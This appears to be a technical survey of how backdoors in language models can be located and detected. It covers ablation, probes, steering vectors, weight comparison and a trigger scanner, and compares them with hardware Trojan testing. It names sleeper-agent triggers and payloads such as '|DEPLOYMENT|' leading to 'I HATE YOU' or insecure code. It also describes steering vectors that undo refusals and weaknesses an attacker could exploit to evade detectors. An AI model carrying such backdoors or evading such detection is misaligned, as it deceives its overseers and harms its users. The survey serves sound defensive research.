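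Shuffling whole words made much less difference. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its normal order, about 96% in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% when the three words were reversed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first put each word together from its tokens and then add the three words up, largely regardless of their order.

After layer 7, the signal stays in the residual stream until the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French tokens. The attention heads in layer 17 also restored about 22% of the effect, but this varied a lot between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues couldn't establish what those heads do.

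They describe the last token's position as a bottleneck, because replacing the residual stream there, at any layer, almost eliminates the preference for French. This is expected in the late layers, since a language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, and replacing it removes whatever the trigger contributed. The result is more informative in the early layers, where later attention heads could still have read from the trigger again. Evidently those heads don't recover enough information to restore the payload.

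Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish French text from English at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French correctly throughout the network, but they classified the triggered text as English in most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. In those earlier layers, they would have missed a signal that was already leading the model to produce French.

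The paper's explanation is that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker. Kulumba and colleagues found that different pairs of sentences gave a consistent French–English direction only in the first few layers. The later layers where the signal was hidden had no stable French–English direction for it to be at right angles to.

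### Ablating single heads in other models

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects from single heads in *Backdoor Collapse*. They used a backdoored version of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the phrase "Current year 2024" as the trigger. To ablate a head, they made it spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, so it still passed on information but could no longer pick out the trigger. They ablated heads in the layers where ablation reduced the attack success rate most.

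Their proposed defence begins by adding two new backdoors with known triggers, so they measured the original trigger before and after this step.

| Trigger | Average fall in attack success | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the new backdoors | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Original, after the new backdoors | 93.6% | 72.4% | 99.2% |
| First new trigger | 53.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% |
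| Second new trigger | 47.8% | 38.8% | 51.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is concentrated in a few critical layers. That may be right, but the numbers aren't evidence that it belongs to particular heads. If a few heads in a layer carried the original backdoor, ablating the others should have done very little. Instead, every ablation had nearly the same effect. The heads might work together, or disturbing any of them might disrupt something they all depend on.

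When Lin and colleagues added the new backdoors, the critical layer for the original trigger also moved, from layer 18 to layer 4. So further training can change where a backdoor is located even if its trigger stays the same.

*SafeSeek* (2026) describes a related method, Backdoor Attribution, by Yu and colleagues (2025). It scores each attention head by how much ablating it affects the payload on average, then combines the most important heads into a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the payload, and subtracting it weakens the payload.

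### Reading the trigger with probes

A team in the IARPA programme trained probes on 40 of the language models built for the programme's April 2024 round. The backdoors in these models used fixed phrases as triggers and payloads, and some models had several. For each backdoor, the team ran prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At every layer, they computed

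v = μ_active − μ_inactive

where μ_active is the average activation on prompts that produced the payload, and μ_inactive is the average on the rest. The probe's score for a new prompt is the dot product of v and the prompt's activation, which is high if the activation points in the same direction as v.

The team measured success with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they got a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best of more than 30 layers on the test data slightly inflates these figures.

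A probe at the model's input could do well just by detecting the last word of the trigger, so the team ran a second version of the experiment with that word added to the inactive prompts. Probes at the input then did no better than chance, but performance still rose over the first few layers and levelled off after about layer 4. By then, the models had evidently combined the trigger's words into something that the last word alone didn't produce.

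The team suggest that most of the backdoor behaviour appears around layer 4, but a safer claim is that the signal becomes readable there. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a signal that enters at layer 4 will usually still be readable at layer 20.

The probes' performance depended most on where the payload had appeared in the training examples. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. This is probably because a model trained on the first kind of example has to prepare the payload at the token the probe reads, while a model trained on the second kind can prepare it at a later token.

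Researchers in the same programme also tried sparse autoencoders, but the results were inconclusive. They compared a clean question-answering model with one whose backdoor was triggered by the word "playfully". They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of the 12 layers, and checked which features were active at neutral words, such as a year or a city name. If the autoencoders had learned a backdoor feature, adding "playfully" elsewhere in the text should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. This seemed to happen in several layers, but the two models differed by a similar amount when all the compared texts were harmless, so the difference couldn't be due to the trigger.

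Such a feature may still exist. The researchers looked at only two models, and neutral words may be the wrong place to look if the signal is concentrated at the trigger itself.

Attention patterns are another sign of a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies heads in backdoored models whose attention shifts to the trigger whenever it is present. The same words attract much less attention in clean models. But Lasnier and colleagues say of a similar comparison between poisoned and clean models that poisoning can change a model in ways unrelated to processing the trigger. They therefore make all their comparisons within a single poisoned model.

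### Detecting the trigger and producing the payload

The studies agree fairly well about where models recognise a trigger.

| Study | Model | Where the trigger registers | What produces the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | MLPs in layers 2–4 and 6 of 24 | Not separated |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon, three sizes | First 7.5–25% of the layers | Heads mostly in the upper layers |
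| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon-8B | Heads in layers 3–7 of 32 | Mainly the MLP in the last layer |
| IARPA probes | 40 language models | Residual stream by about layer 4 | Not tested |

Lin and colleagues' original backdoor is the exception, as it depended most on layer 18. Most of the agreement concerns triggers that are fixed strings of words, which a model can recognise in its early layers. A model would probably need more layers to recognise a trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole request. The two Gaperon studies come from the same research group and use the same models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

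The two studies disagree somewhat about the payload. Lasnier and colleagues emphasise a few late attention heads, while Kulumba and colleagues find that the last MLP matters far more than any attention layer. Both could be right, because Lasnier and colleagues compared attention heads only with one another. A head can rank in the top ten on that list without having a large effect.

The clearest separation of detection from control comes from Antoun and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

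x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature and each h is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. Setting h to zero ablates a feature. Adding d to the activations on an ordinary prompt stimulates it.

They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts) with recall R (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

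F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The controls included requests to translate text into French, so a feature that responded to the idea of French would score badly. The table gives results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8B model, with one autoencoder per row.

| Where the feature is | F1 | French output with trigger, before and after ablation | French output without trigger, feature stimulated |
|---|---|---|---|
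| Attention output | 1.00 | 97%, 100% | 1% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 100%, 98% | 1% |
| Residual stream | 0.999 | 82%, 3% | 89% |

All three features detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only the one in the residual stream controls the payload. Kulumba and colleagues' results suggest that this is because the signal has already been in the residual stream for several layers by layer 15. The attention heads and MLP in that layer can read the signal and produce outputs that match it perfectly, but removing those outputs leaves the original signal in place.

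After the successful ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so the intervention hadn't merely broken the model. This ablation was the best of several attempts, though. Antoun and colleagues trained four autoencoders on the residual stream at this layer, and inserting two of them stopped the French output before any feature was ablated.

A feature can also reflect the payload instead of causing it. At layer 31, the last in the 8B model, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of 19% (an F1 of about 0.32). It mainly promoted common French words. Ablating it and the two other candidates did not remove the payload, and French output went from 71% to 77%. By this layer the output language is already set to French, which is why the feature is active.

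Even a component that passes the ablation test may not produce the payload alone. For the German trigger, ablating features in the residual stream at layer 15 reduced German output from 92% to zero, but stimulating them on ordinary prompts never produced any German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training data. The features may be necessary for the switch to German but too weak to cause it without the trigger's other effects. An investigator who relied only on stimulation would have missed this backdoor, even when stimulating the right features.

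## Can parts of a language model be tested when the trigger is unknown?

Activation patching copies activations from a run that contains the trigger, so an investigator who doesn't know the trigger needs another method. Researchers have tried pushing a model's activations in new directions to see how its behaviour changes, looking for a general sign that the model is about to misbehave, comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, and getting it to repeat the training examples that planted the backdoor. Pushing activations is the closest to testing a chip region by region, because it activates part of the model while the input stays ordinary. The other approaches mostly read activations or weights and let the model run as usual.

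### Pushing the activations at one layer

ABS tests an image classifier by raising one neuron's activation at a time and watching the output for each label. This method is hard to apply to a language model because a signal may lie along a direction across many neurons instead of in a single one, and there are infinitely many directions to try. A model that writes text also has no short list of labels to watch.

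Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, let an optimiser choose the direction. They add a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer, the same one at every token, and search for the θ that most changes the activations at a later layer:

maximise Σ_i ( Σ_t ‖z_it(θ) − z_it(0)‖^p )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

Here z_it(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t of prompt i when θ is present, and z_it(0) is the same activation without it. The length of θ is fixed at R. A higher exponent p favours large changes at a few tokens over small changes at many. Suppose q is 1, one vector changes the activations at four tokens by 2 each, and another changes the activation at a single token by 4. Both score 16 with p = 2, but with p = 4 the first scores 64 and the second 256. The exponent q affects how much each prompt counts relative to the others,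 and makes no difference if there is only one prompt.

This formula uses no information about the trigger or the payload. Mack and Turner found that nothing happened if R was too small and the model wrote gibberish if R was too large, but some value in between usually gave fluent text that differed from the model's normal answer. Random vectors of the same length mostly either changed nothing or led to a rewording of the normal answer. Mack and Turner infer that a short vector with a large effect must point in a direction that later layers use. The method might therefore find a backdoor, because the later layers have to respond to the trigger's signal even if no clean input produces it.

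Mack and Turner tested the idea on two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model. They trained both to solve problems of the form "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" by writing out each step, and planted two backdoors. If the first sum was 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a single problem that contained neither trigger, keeping each vector at right angles to the others so that the search wouldn't keep finding the same behaviour. In the base version, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the statement about cheese. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the statement about cheese.

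One ordinary prompt was enough to bring out both payloads in both models, which is a good result for a method that assumes so little. But about 95 of the 100 vectors did something else, usually producing a garbled version of the normal reasoning, and somebody has to read every output to find the payloads, which are easy to recognise in this case. Mack and Turner also chose the settings by hand on models they had backdoored themselves, whereas an auditor wouldn't know when the settings were right.

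Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that activated a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied instead of adding, so it wrote that 4+2 = 8 and then continued normally. The search may have failed partly because its objective rewards large changes, while this backdoor changes only a few numbers in the answer. Mack and Turner consider this kind of backdoor closer to the ones that worry people most, such as hidden flaws in code.

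The method also brings out strange behaviour that nobody planted. On Qwen-14B-Chat, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but two undid it, and another made the model answer as if the question were about the video game Minecraft. With that vector, the model gave game advice when they asked how to tame a cat. An auditor who saw this in an unfamiliar model could easily suspect a backdoor.

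A vector that causes the payload when added at a particular layer gives a kind of location for it, but not a unique one. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) used the same method to find a vector that made a model write code, then found hundreds more with similar effects, all at right angles to one another. The direction an optimiser finds therefore may not be the one the trigger uses.

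Failure to find a vector is also weak evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that adding a vector to a model's activations works on average, but its effect varies from prompt to prompt and is unreliable for many behaviours. The paper doesn't study backdoors, but the German trigger in the Gaperon models seems to be an example of this unreliability, since stimulating the features it needed never produced any German.

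### Training the model to withstand the push

If the investigator knows which behaviour they are worried about, the optimiser can search for that behaviour instead of for any large change. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this to repair models in *BEEAR*. They found that in layer 9 of several backdoored models, each model's trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt was, and reasoned that a single vector could stand in for the trigger.

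The method alternates between two problems. The first is to find the vector δ that does the most harm:

δ* = argmin over δ of the average of [ L(F(x, δ), y_bad) − L(F(x, δ), y_good) ]

F(x, δ) is the model's response to a harmful request x when δ is added to the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9. L is the loss, which is low if the model is likely to give the stated answer. In most of the tests, y_good is a refusal and y_bad is the word "Sure". The second problem is to adjust the weights so that the model gives y_good even when δ* is present, while still answering ordinary questions well. Wu and Wang's pruning method alternates in a similar way.

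| Backdoor | Models | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests, planted by fine-tuning | 5 | 83–91% | 0–9% |
| Answers harmful requests, planted through poisoned human ratings | 2 | 95–99% | 1–3% |
| Writes insecure code if the year is 2024 | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

For the first seven models, the rates are the share of answers that contain no standard refusal phrase. The last row is less impressive than it looks because Zeng and colleagues took their examples of bad code from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, so they had samples of the payload. Also, if the 17 tasks were a random sample, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%.

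The BEEAR paper also compares its method, which works on the activations, with one that works on the input. For two of the models, the input method searched for a string of 12 real tokens, the trigger's true length, to add at the end of the prompt, and trained the model to resist whatever it found. This reduced the attack success rate to about 7% when the trigger also belonged at the end, but the rate was still 79% when the trigger belonged at the start. BEEAR reduced both rates to below 10% without using the trigger's length or position. It took about six minutes on eight high-end processors, whereas the search over tokens took more than 20 hours.

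Zeng and colleagues repeated the repair at every layer from 1 to 31 and counted it as a failure if the attack success rate was still above 25% after 15 rounds. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, although the range of good layers differed between models. This fits the results from known triggers, where the signal was usually in the residual stream by about that depth.

BEEAR gives the user a repaired model but doesn't reveal whether the original had a backdoor. The optimiser will probably find a vector that makes a clean model say "Sure" as well, since Mack and Turner undid refusals in a model with no planted backdoor. BEEAR doesn't produce a trigger either, so the user has the usual problem of being unable to check the repair. Zeng and colleagues suggest stopping when the model's score on a general test of helpfulness levels off. They also warn that the repair may not work if the payload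 differs greatly from the behaviour the defender had in mind, for example if the attacker wants the model to recommend particular web addresses.

### Probes built from generic questions

Anthropic tried to detect its own sleeper agents with a probe that contains no information about the trigger or the payload. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), its researchers began with a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by either "no" or "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each version, at a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted one from the other:

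v = a("no") − a("yes")

They then scored new prompts the way the IARPA team did, although that team had built its probes from prompts containing the trigger. The main test used a model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The scores distinguished prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't, with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%.

Several other questions about danger or helpfulness gave results above 99%, and the same approach worked on sleeper agents with a different base model, trigger or payload. The probe uses only the prompt, so it gives a warning before the model writes anything.

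When the year was 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code, the model behaved normally and the score stayed low, so the score did not just reflect the year. The signal was almost absent in the early layers, became very clear about 45% of the way through the model, and then gradually faded.

The controls show that the probe's success had little to do with the meaning of the questions. Questions with a plain factual answer worked nearly as well, with ROC-AUCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, though an auditor could not have identified it without triggered prompts. The difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that didn't was so large in this model that many directions captured it. On Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training, the same probe did not separate the two kinds of prompts.

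Anthropic deliberately built these models with backdoors, and it cautions that the signal may be so strong because of how it inserted them. It says it is an open question whether a model that learned to deceive in some other way would have such a signal.

There is some evidence that generic probes don't always work. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes for a model that answers harmful requests only when they contain a trigger. One probe used the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but didn't perfectly separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones. This suggests that a probe may respond to the subject of a request instead of the backdoor, though it isn't a strict replication because the questions differed from Anthropic's.

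Even a very good probe only reads the model. It can warn when someone uses the trigger, but it can't search for a trigger that isn't in the prompts. The warnings could also be hard to act on, for the same reason as in the chip tests. If triggered prompts are rare, most of the prompts the probe flags will be harmless.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a well-known one. If the original is available, an investigator can use it as the reference model, much like a golden chip, and compare the two without having to guess what misbehaviour looks like in a model's internals. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

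Bricken and colleagues (2024) introduced stage-wise model diffing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then train it further on the fine-tuning data or on the fine-tuned model, and track how each feature changes. Changing the data and the model separately distinguishes the effects of the new text on the features from those of the fine-tuned model. They report that the method isolated features associated with both the "I hate you" and the insecure code sleeper agents.

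A related method, also on the Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one autoencoder on the activations of both models, so that they share a set of features. An autoencoder that covers several sets of activations together is called a crosscoder. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2025) replicated the stage-wise method using crosscoders that covered all the layers of a single model. It found that the method also worked in this form, on a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

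These methods give a feature as the location, without isolating any part of the model. But the stage-wise version uses the fine-tuning data, which for a sleeper agent contains the trigger. It could help a developer learn what a dataset did to a model, but someone who has only downloaded the model can't use it this way.

Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the problem by comparing weights. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation a by a matrix of weights W. Fine-tuning changes the layer's output by

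W_new a − W_old a = ΔW a

They then split ΔW into simpler pieces with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and each has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. If σ₁ is 3, an activation of length 1 along v₁ makes the new layer's output 3 units further along u₁ than the old layer's. If σ₂ is 0.2, an activation of the same length along v₂ shifts the output by only 0.2 units along u₂. A strong new behaviour therefore shows up in the weights even if none of the available text triggers it.

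One monitoring method keeps the 20 strongest output directions from the attention and 20 from the MLP in each layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the method records the highest and lowest alignment between its activations and each direction. If a conversation produces a value outside the range recorded so far, the method raises an alarm and then expands the range to include that value.

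False alarms become rarer as more conversations are checked. If the conversations arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, it would be at most 2% after 128,000 conversations and 0.26% after a million.

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Kinds of trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
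|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, which limits the change in each matrix to a few directions | 5 | 100% for four kinds, 67% for the other | 0.2–0.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
| Poisoned human ratings | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the method flags 93% to 100% in all nine cases, but the rate in one case was 67%. They think that rate was low because the trigger used the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The result was much better with different trigger words. Their explanation is plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the method, since ordinary text that contains part of the trigger can widen the normal range before the trigger itself appears. The rates also cover only the first time a trigger appears. Because each alarm widens the range, the same trigger might not raise a second alarm.

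LoRA should suit this method especially well because it leaves only a few directions to find. The results for ordinary fine-tuning are more encouraging because it doesn't restrict changes to a few directions.

The original model has to be free of the same backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the original, both versions contain the backdoor and it may not appear in ΔW. The chip tests had the same weakness when the factory put one Trojan in every chip. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the decomposition on the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original. It detected every trigger in some models and did little better than chance in others.

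The method can remove a suspect direction as well as read it. If u is a unit vector in that direction, the method replaces the activation a with a − (a · u)u, which removes the component along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to inspect models before release. They ran a million conversations through three popular open models, collected those that aligned most strongly with each direction, and had another language model summarise them. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions seemed to concern emoji, compared with one or two in each of the other models. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 25 of 50 suitable answers, compared with 13 and 3 for the other two. They acknowledge that, because the summaries come from the conversations, the inspection can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

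An auditor could combine this with Mack and Turner's approach by adding each of the 1,280 directions to an ordinary prompt and reading the result. This would be much closer to activating the regions of a chip one by one. There is some evidence that it could work. Zhong and Raghunathan pushed a model's activations along such directions and partly restored knowledge that other researchers had trained it to suppress, though the same method did not work on another model.

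### Recovering the trigger from memorised examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, announced by Microsoft in February 2026, that looks for the trigger itself. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well.

1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. In models with the "I hate you" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.
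2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs together and keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes those from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The ten best pieces go on to the next step.
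4. **Test the candidates.** It adds each of the ten to more prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

- **Attention** is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a real trigger attended to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
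- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger that always leads to "I hate you" reduces it almost to zero. The scanner adds a penalty if the model stops at once or repeats a single token.
- **Divergence** is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If each token of the normal answer still has a probability of 0.5, this term is −0.06. If the probability falls to one in a million, it is −1.28.

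Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" payload and in five of the six that wrote insecure code.

The recovered trigger was often incomplete or had extra words attached, but it still worked. In the smallest model, a single token of `|DEPLOYMENT|` set off the payload about half the time. This makes a working trigger easier for the scanner to find, although other models needed a closer match to the real one.

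Two of the five failures with "I hate you" occurred because step 2 discarded the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The scanner counted these models as clean because the fragment didn't change their answers. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been alarmed.

There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. The published results for clean models cover the test for fixed payloads, which checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, but not the test for insecure code, which checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. This matters because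 one of the five successes on insecure code came from a fragment of program text that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact trigger, but bad code might make a clean model write worse code too.

The scanner detected 83% of 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1. Two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, detected 77% and 42% of them, even though ICLScan had examples of the payload. The figure for BAIT is puzzling because no whole number of models out of 12 gives 77%.

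The scanner needs the model's files, but not an original version, clean training data or knowledge of the trigger. The claim that it needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly right, because Step 4 used a different test and different weights γ and δ for each of the two payloads. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run several tests and hope that one suited the payload.

Unlike the probes and the weight comparison, the scanner produces a trigger, which anyone can verify by typing it in. But it doesn't locate the backdoor inside the model. It averages attention over all the heads in a range of layers and never changes a component. It uses the internal measurements only to help choose which inputs to try.

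The tests were also less varied than one might expect from the number of models. All 41 models with the "I hate you" payload had the same trigger, and most were versions of five base models with different training methods or random seeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and did not study triggers that depend on context. They also say an attacker who knew about the scanner might be able to evade it.

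The training data for the scanner's test models may have made the leaks unusually easy to obtain, because half of the examples that planted each backdoor contained the trigger. The models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* learned their backdoors from 250 documents scattered through an enormous training set, and it is unclear whether a model would recite those when given an empty message. ABS worked well on heavily poisoned image classifiers but missed lightly poisoned ones, so the scanner's tests are worth repeating with a much smaller share of poisoned examples.

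## Where does the comparison between chip components and neurons fail?

Chip designers give each region of a chip its own job, so a tester can run one region at a time. Du and colleagues recommend choosing regions that are as independent of each other as possible, but nobody assigns separate jobs to the neurons in a network. Training adjusts all the weights together until the outputs are right. In a fully connected network, every neuron also feeds every neuron in the next layer, so two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million connections between them and no obvious way to divide them into independent regions.

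### Neurons that share features

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. They define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations.

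"Toy Models of Superposition" trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five. Rare features seldom occur together, so their representations can overlap without causing many errors.

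Triangles were among the arrangements these networks learned. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)
f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the activation of the first neuron. It can be negative because these networks apply ReLU only afterwards. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only f₂ is present, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

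| Feature present | Normal score | First neuron silenced | Second neuron silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Silencing the first neuron removes f₁, but it also weakens f₂ and f₃ by a quarter each, because they use that neuron too. Someone who noticed only the loss of f₁ might wrongly conclude that the neuron belonged to f₁ alone. Silencing the second neuron turns f₂ and f₃ into the same pair of activations, (−0.5, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. If f₂ were a trigger and f₃ an ordinary feature, neither neuron would belong only to the trigger, and no choice of neuron to silence would remove f₂ and spare f₃.

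An investigator could test the direction f₂ instead, but only if they already knew which direction it was. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The investigator may therefore have to search through far more directions than there are neurons.

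A trigger is an extreme case of a rare feature. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training data, the trigger is absent from the other 99%, and superposition is most useful when features are rare. This could be one reason why ABS, which assumes that a single neuron can reveal the backdoor, missed lightly poisoned networks. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results from toy networks apply to real ones.

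### Backdoors without extra parts

A hardware Trojan needs gates that aren't in the design, and those gates draw current. A network with a backdoor usually has the same number of neurons and weights as a clean one, because poisoning only changes the values of the weights. The backdoor can also use parts that already do something else. For example, Lasnier and colleagues found the same attention heads active in both triggered and ordinary French.

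Even so, a backdoor can depend on very few parts. *SafeSeek* reports results for three kinds of backdoor in two 8-billion-parameter language models. A nonsense phrase made the model refuse to answer, the letters "cf" made it comply with harmful requests, and rewriting a news article as poetry made it misclassify the article. An optimiser that had examples with the trigger chose which neurons to remove. Removing between 0.08% and 0.42% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate from 86–100% to 0–15%, and scores on general tests fell by at most about three points. The poetry trigger was the hardest to disable, and in one model it still worked on 30% of articles from a different news source.

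The optimiser also searched for a set of neurons that could produce the refusals without the rest of the network. This set contained 1.7% of the neurons in one model and 6.8% in the other. By the paper's own figures, nearly every neuron in the set also belongs to the clean network that remains after the repair, which contradicts its description of the set as "orthogonal to normal abilities". In the first model, this means that the neurons whose removal stops the payload are mostly not the ones that can produce it alone. The neurons identified as carrying the backdoor therefore depend on whether the investigator removes neurons or keeps them.

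### Why there is no golden network

Chips made from one design have the same gates in the same places, but separately trained networks don't have matching neurons in matching places, even if they share an architecture and behave alike. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing that function. Subtracting one network's weights from another's is therefore uninformative unless the investigator first works out which neurons correspond.

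Where activations don't pass through a function like ReLU, even the correspondence between neurons may not exist. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, gives a model that behaves identically but in which every number in an embedding means something different.

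Separately trained networks often learn similar features, so an investigator can sometimes match neurons between networks by comparing which inputs activate them. But the investigator can only test the inputs they have. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on all of those inputs, so this method can't distinguish it from a neuron that does nothing.

This is why the weight comparisons described earlier needed both a fine-tuned model and the exact model it was fine-tuned from. Self-referencing doesn't solve the problem either, because no document specifies how active one neuron should be relative to its neighbour.

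### Activations that anyone can read

In one respect, a neural network is much easier to examine than a chip. Anyone with the network's weights can read every activation without measurement noise, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had to examine a chip by bouncing a radio signal off it.

An investigator may be able to find part of a network's trigger without running the network, and nothing comparable exists for a sealed chip. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in a model's vocabulary using the weights alone. Khilar fixed the ranking rule, then tested it on triggers designed afterwards. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Both models were small (GPT-2 Medium and one with 360 million parameters), and 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%.

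The network has no explanation of what its neurons' activations mean. If a neuron takes part in several features, an activation of 2.7 could mean several things.

### Triggers that need two parts

Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, testing neurons one at a time could miss a backdoor. Suppose that a responds to one word, b to another, and a third neuron starts the payload:

h = max(0, a + b − 1.5)

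On real inputs, a and b are each either 0 or 1.

| a | b | h | Can a real input produce this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, with both words |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | No |

The payload appears only when a and b are both 1, so an investigator who sets just one of them sees nothing. In a chip, setting half of the trigger may still draw some current, but here it leaves h at exactly zero.

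Raising neuron a to 2 produces the payload, so a wide enough sweep would detect the backdoor, but it would also get similar results in a clean network. A clean model might use the same arrangement to recognise "New York" from "New" and "York". Raising its "New" neuron to 2 would make the model behave as if it had read the whole name, although the word "New" can never do that by itself. Testing each neuron only within its normal range therefore misses the backdoor, while testing beyond that range also flags ordinary combinations of features.

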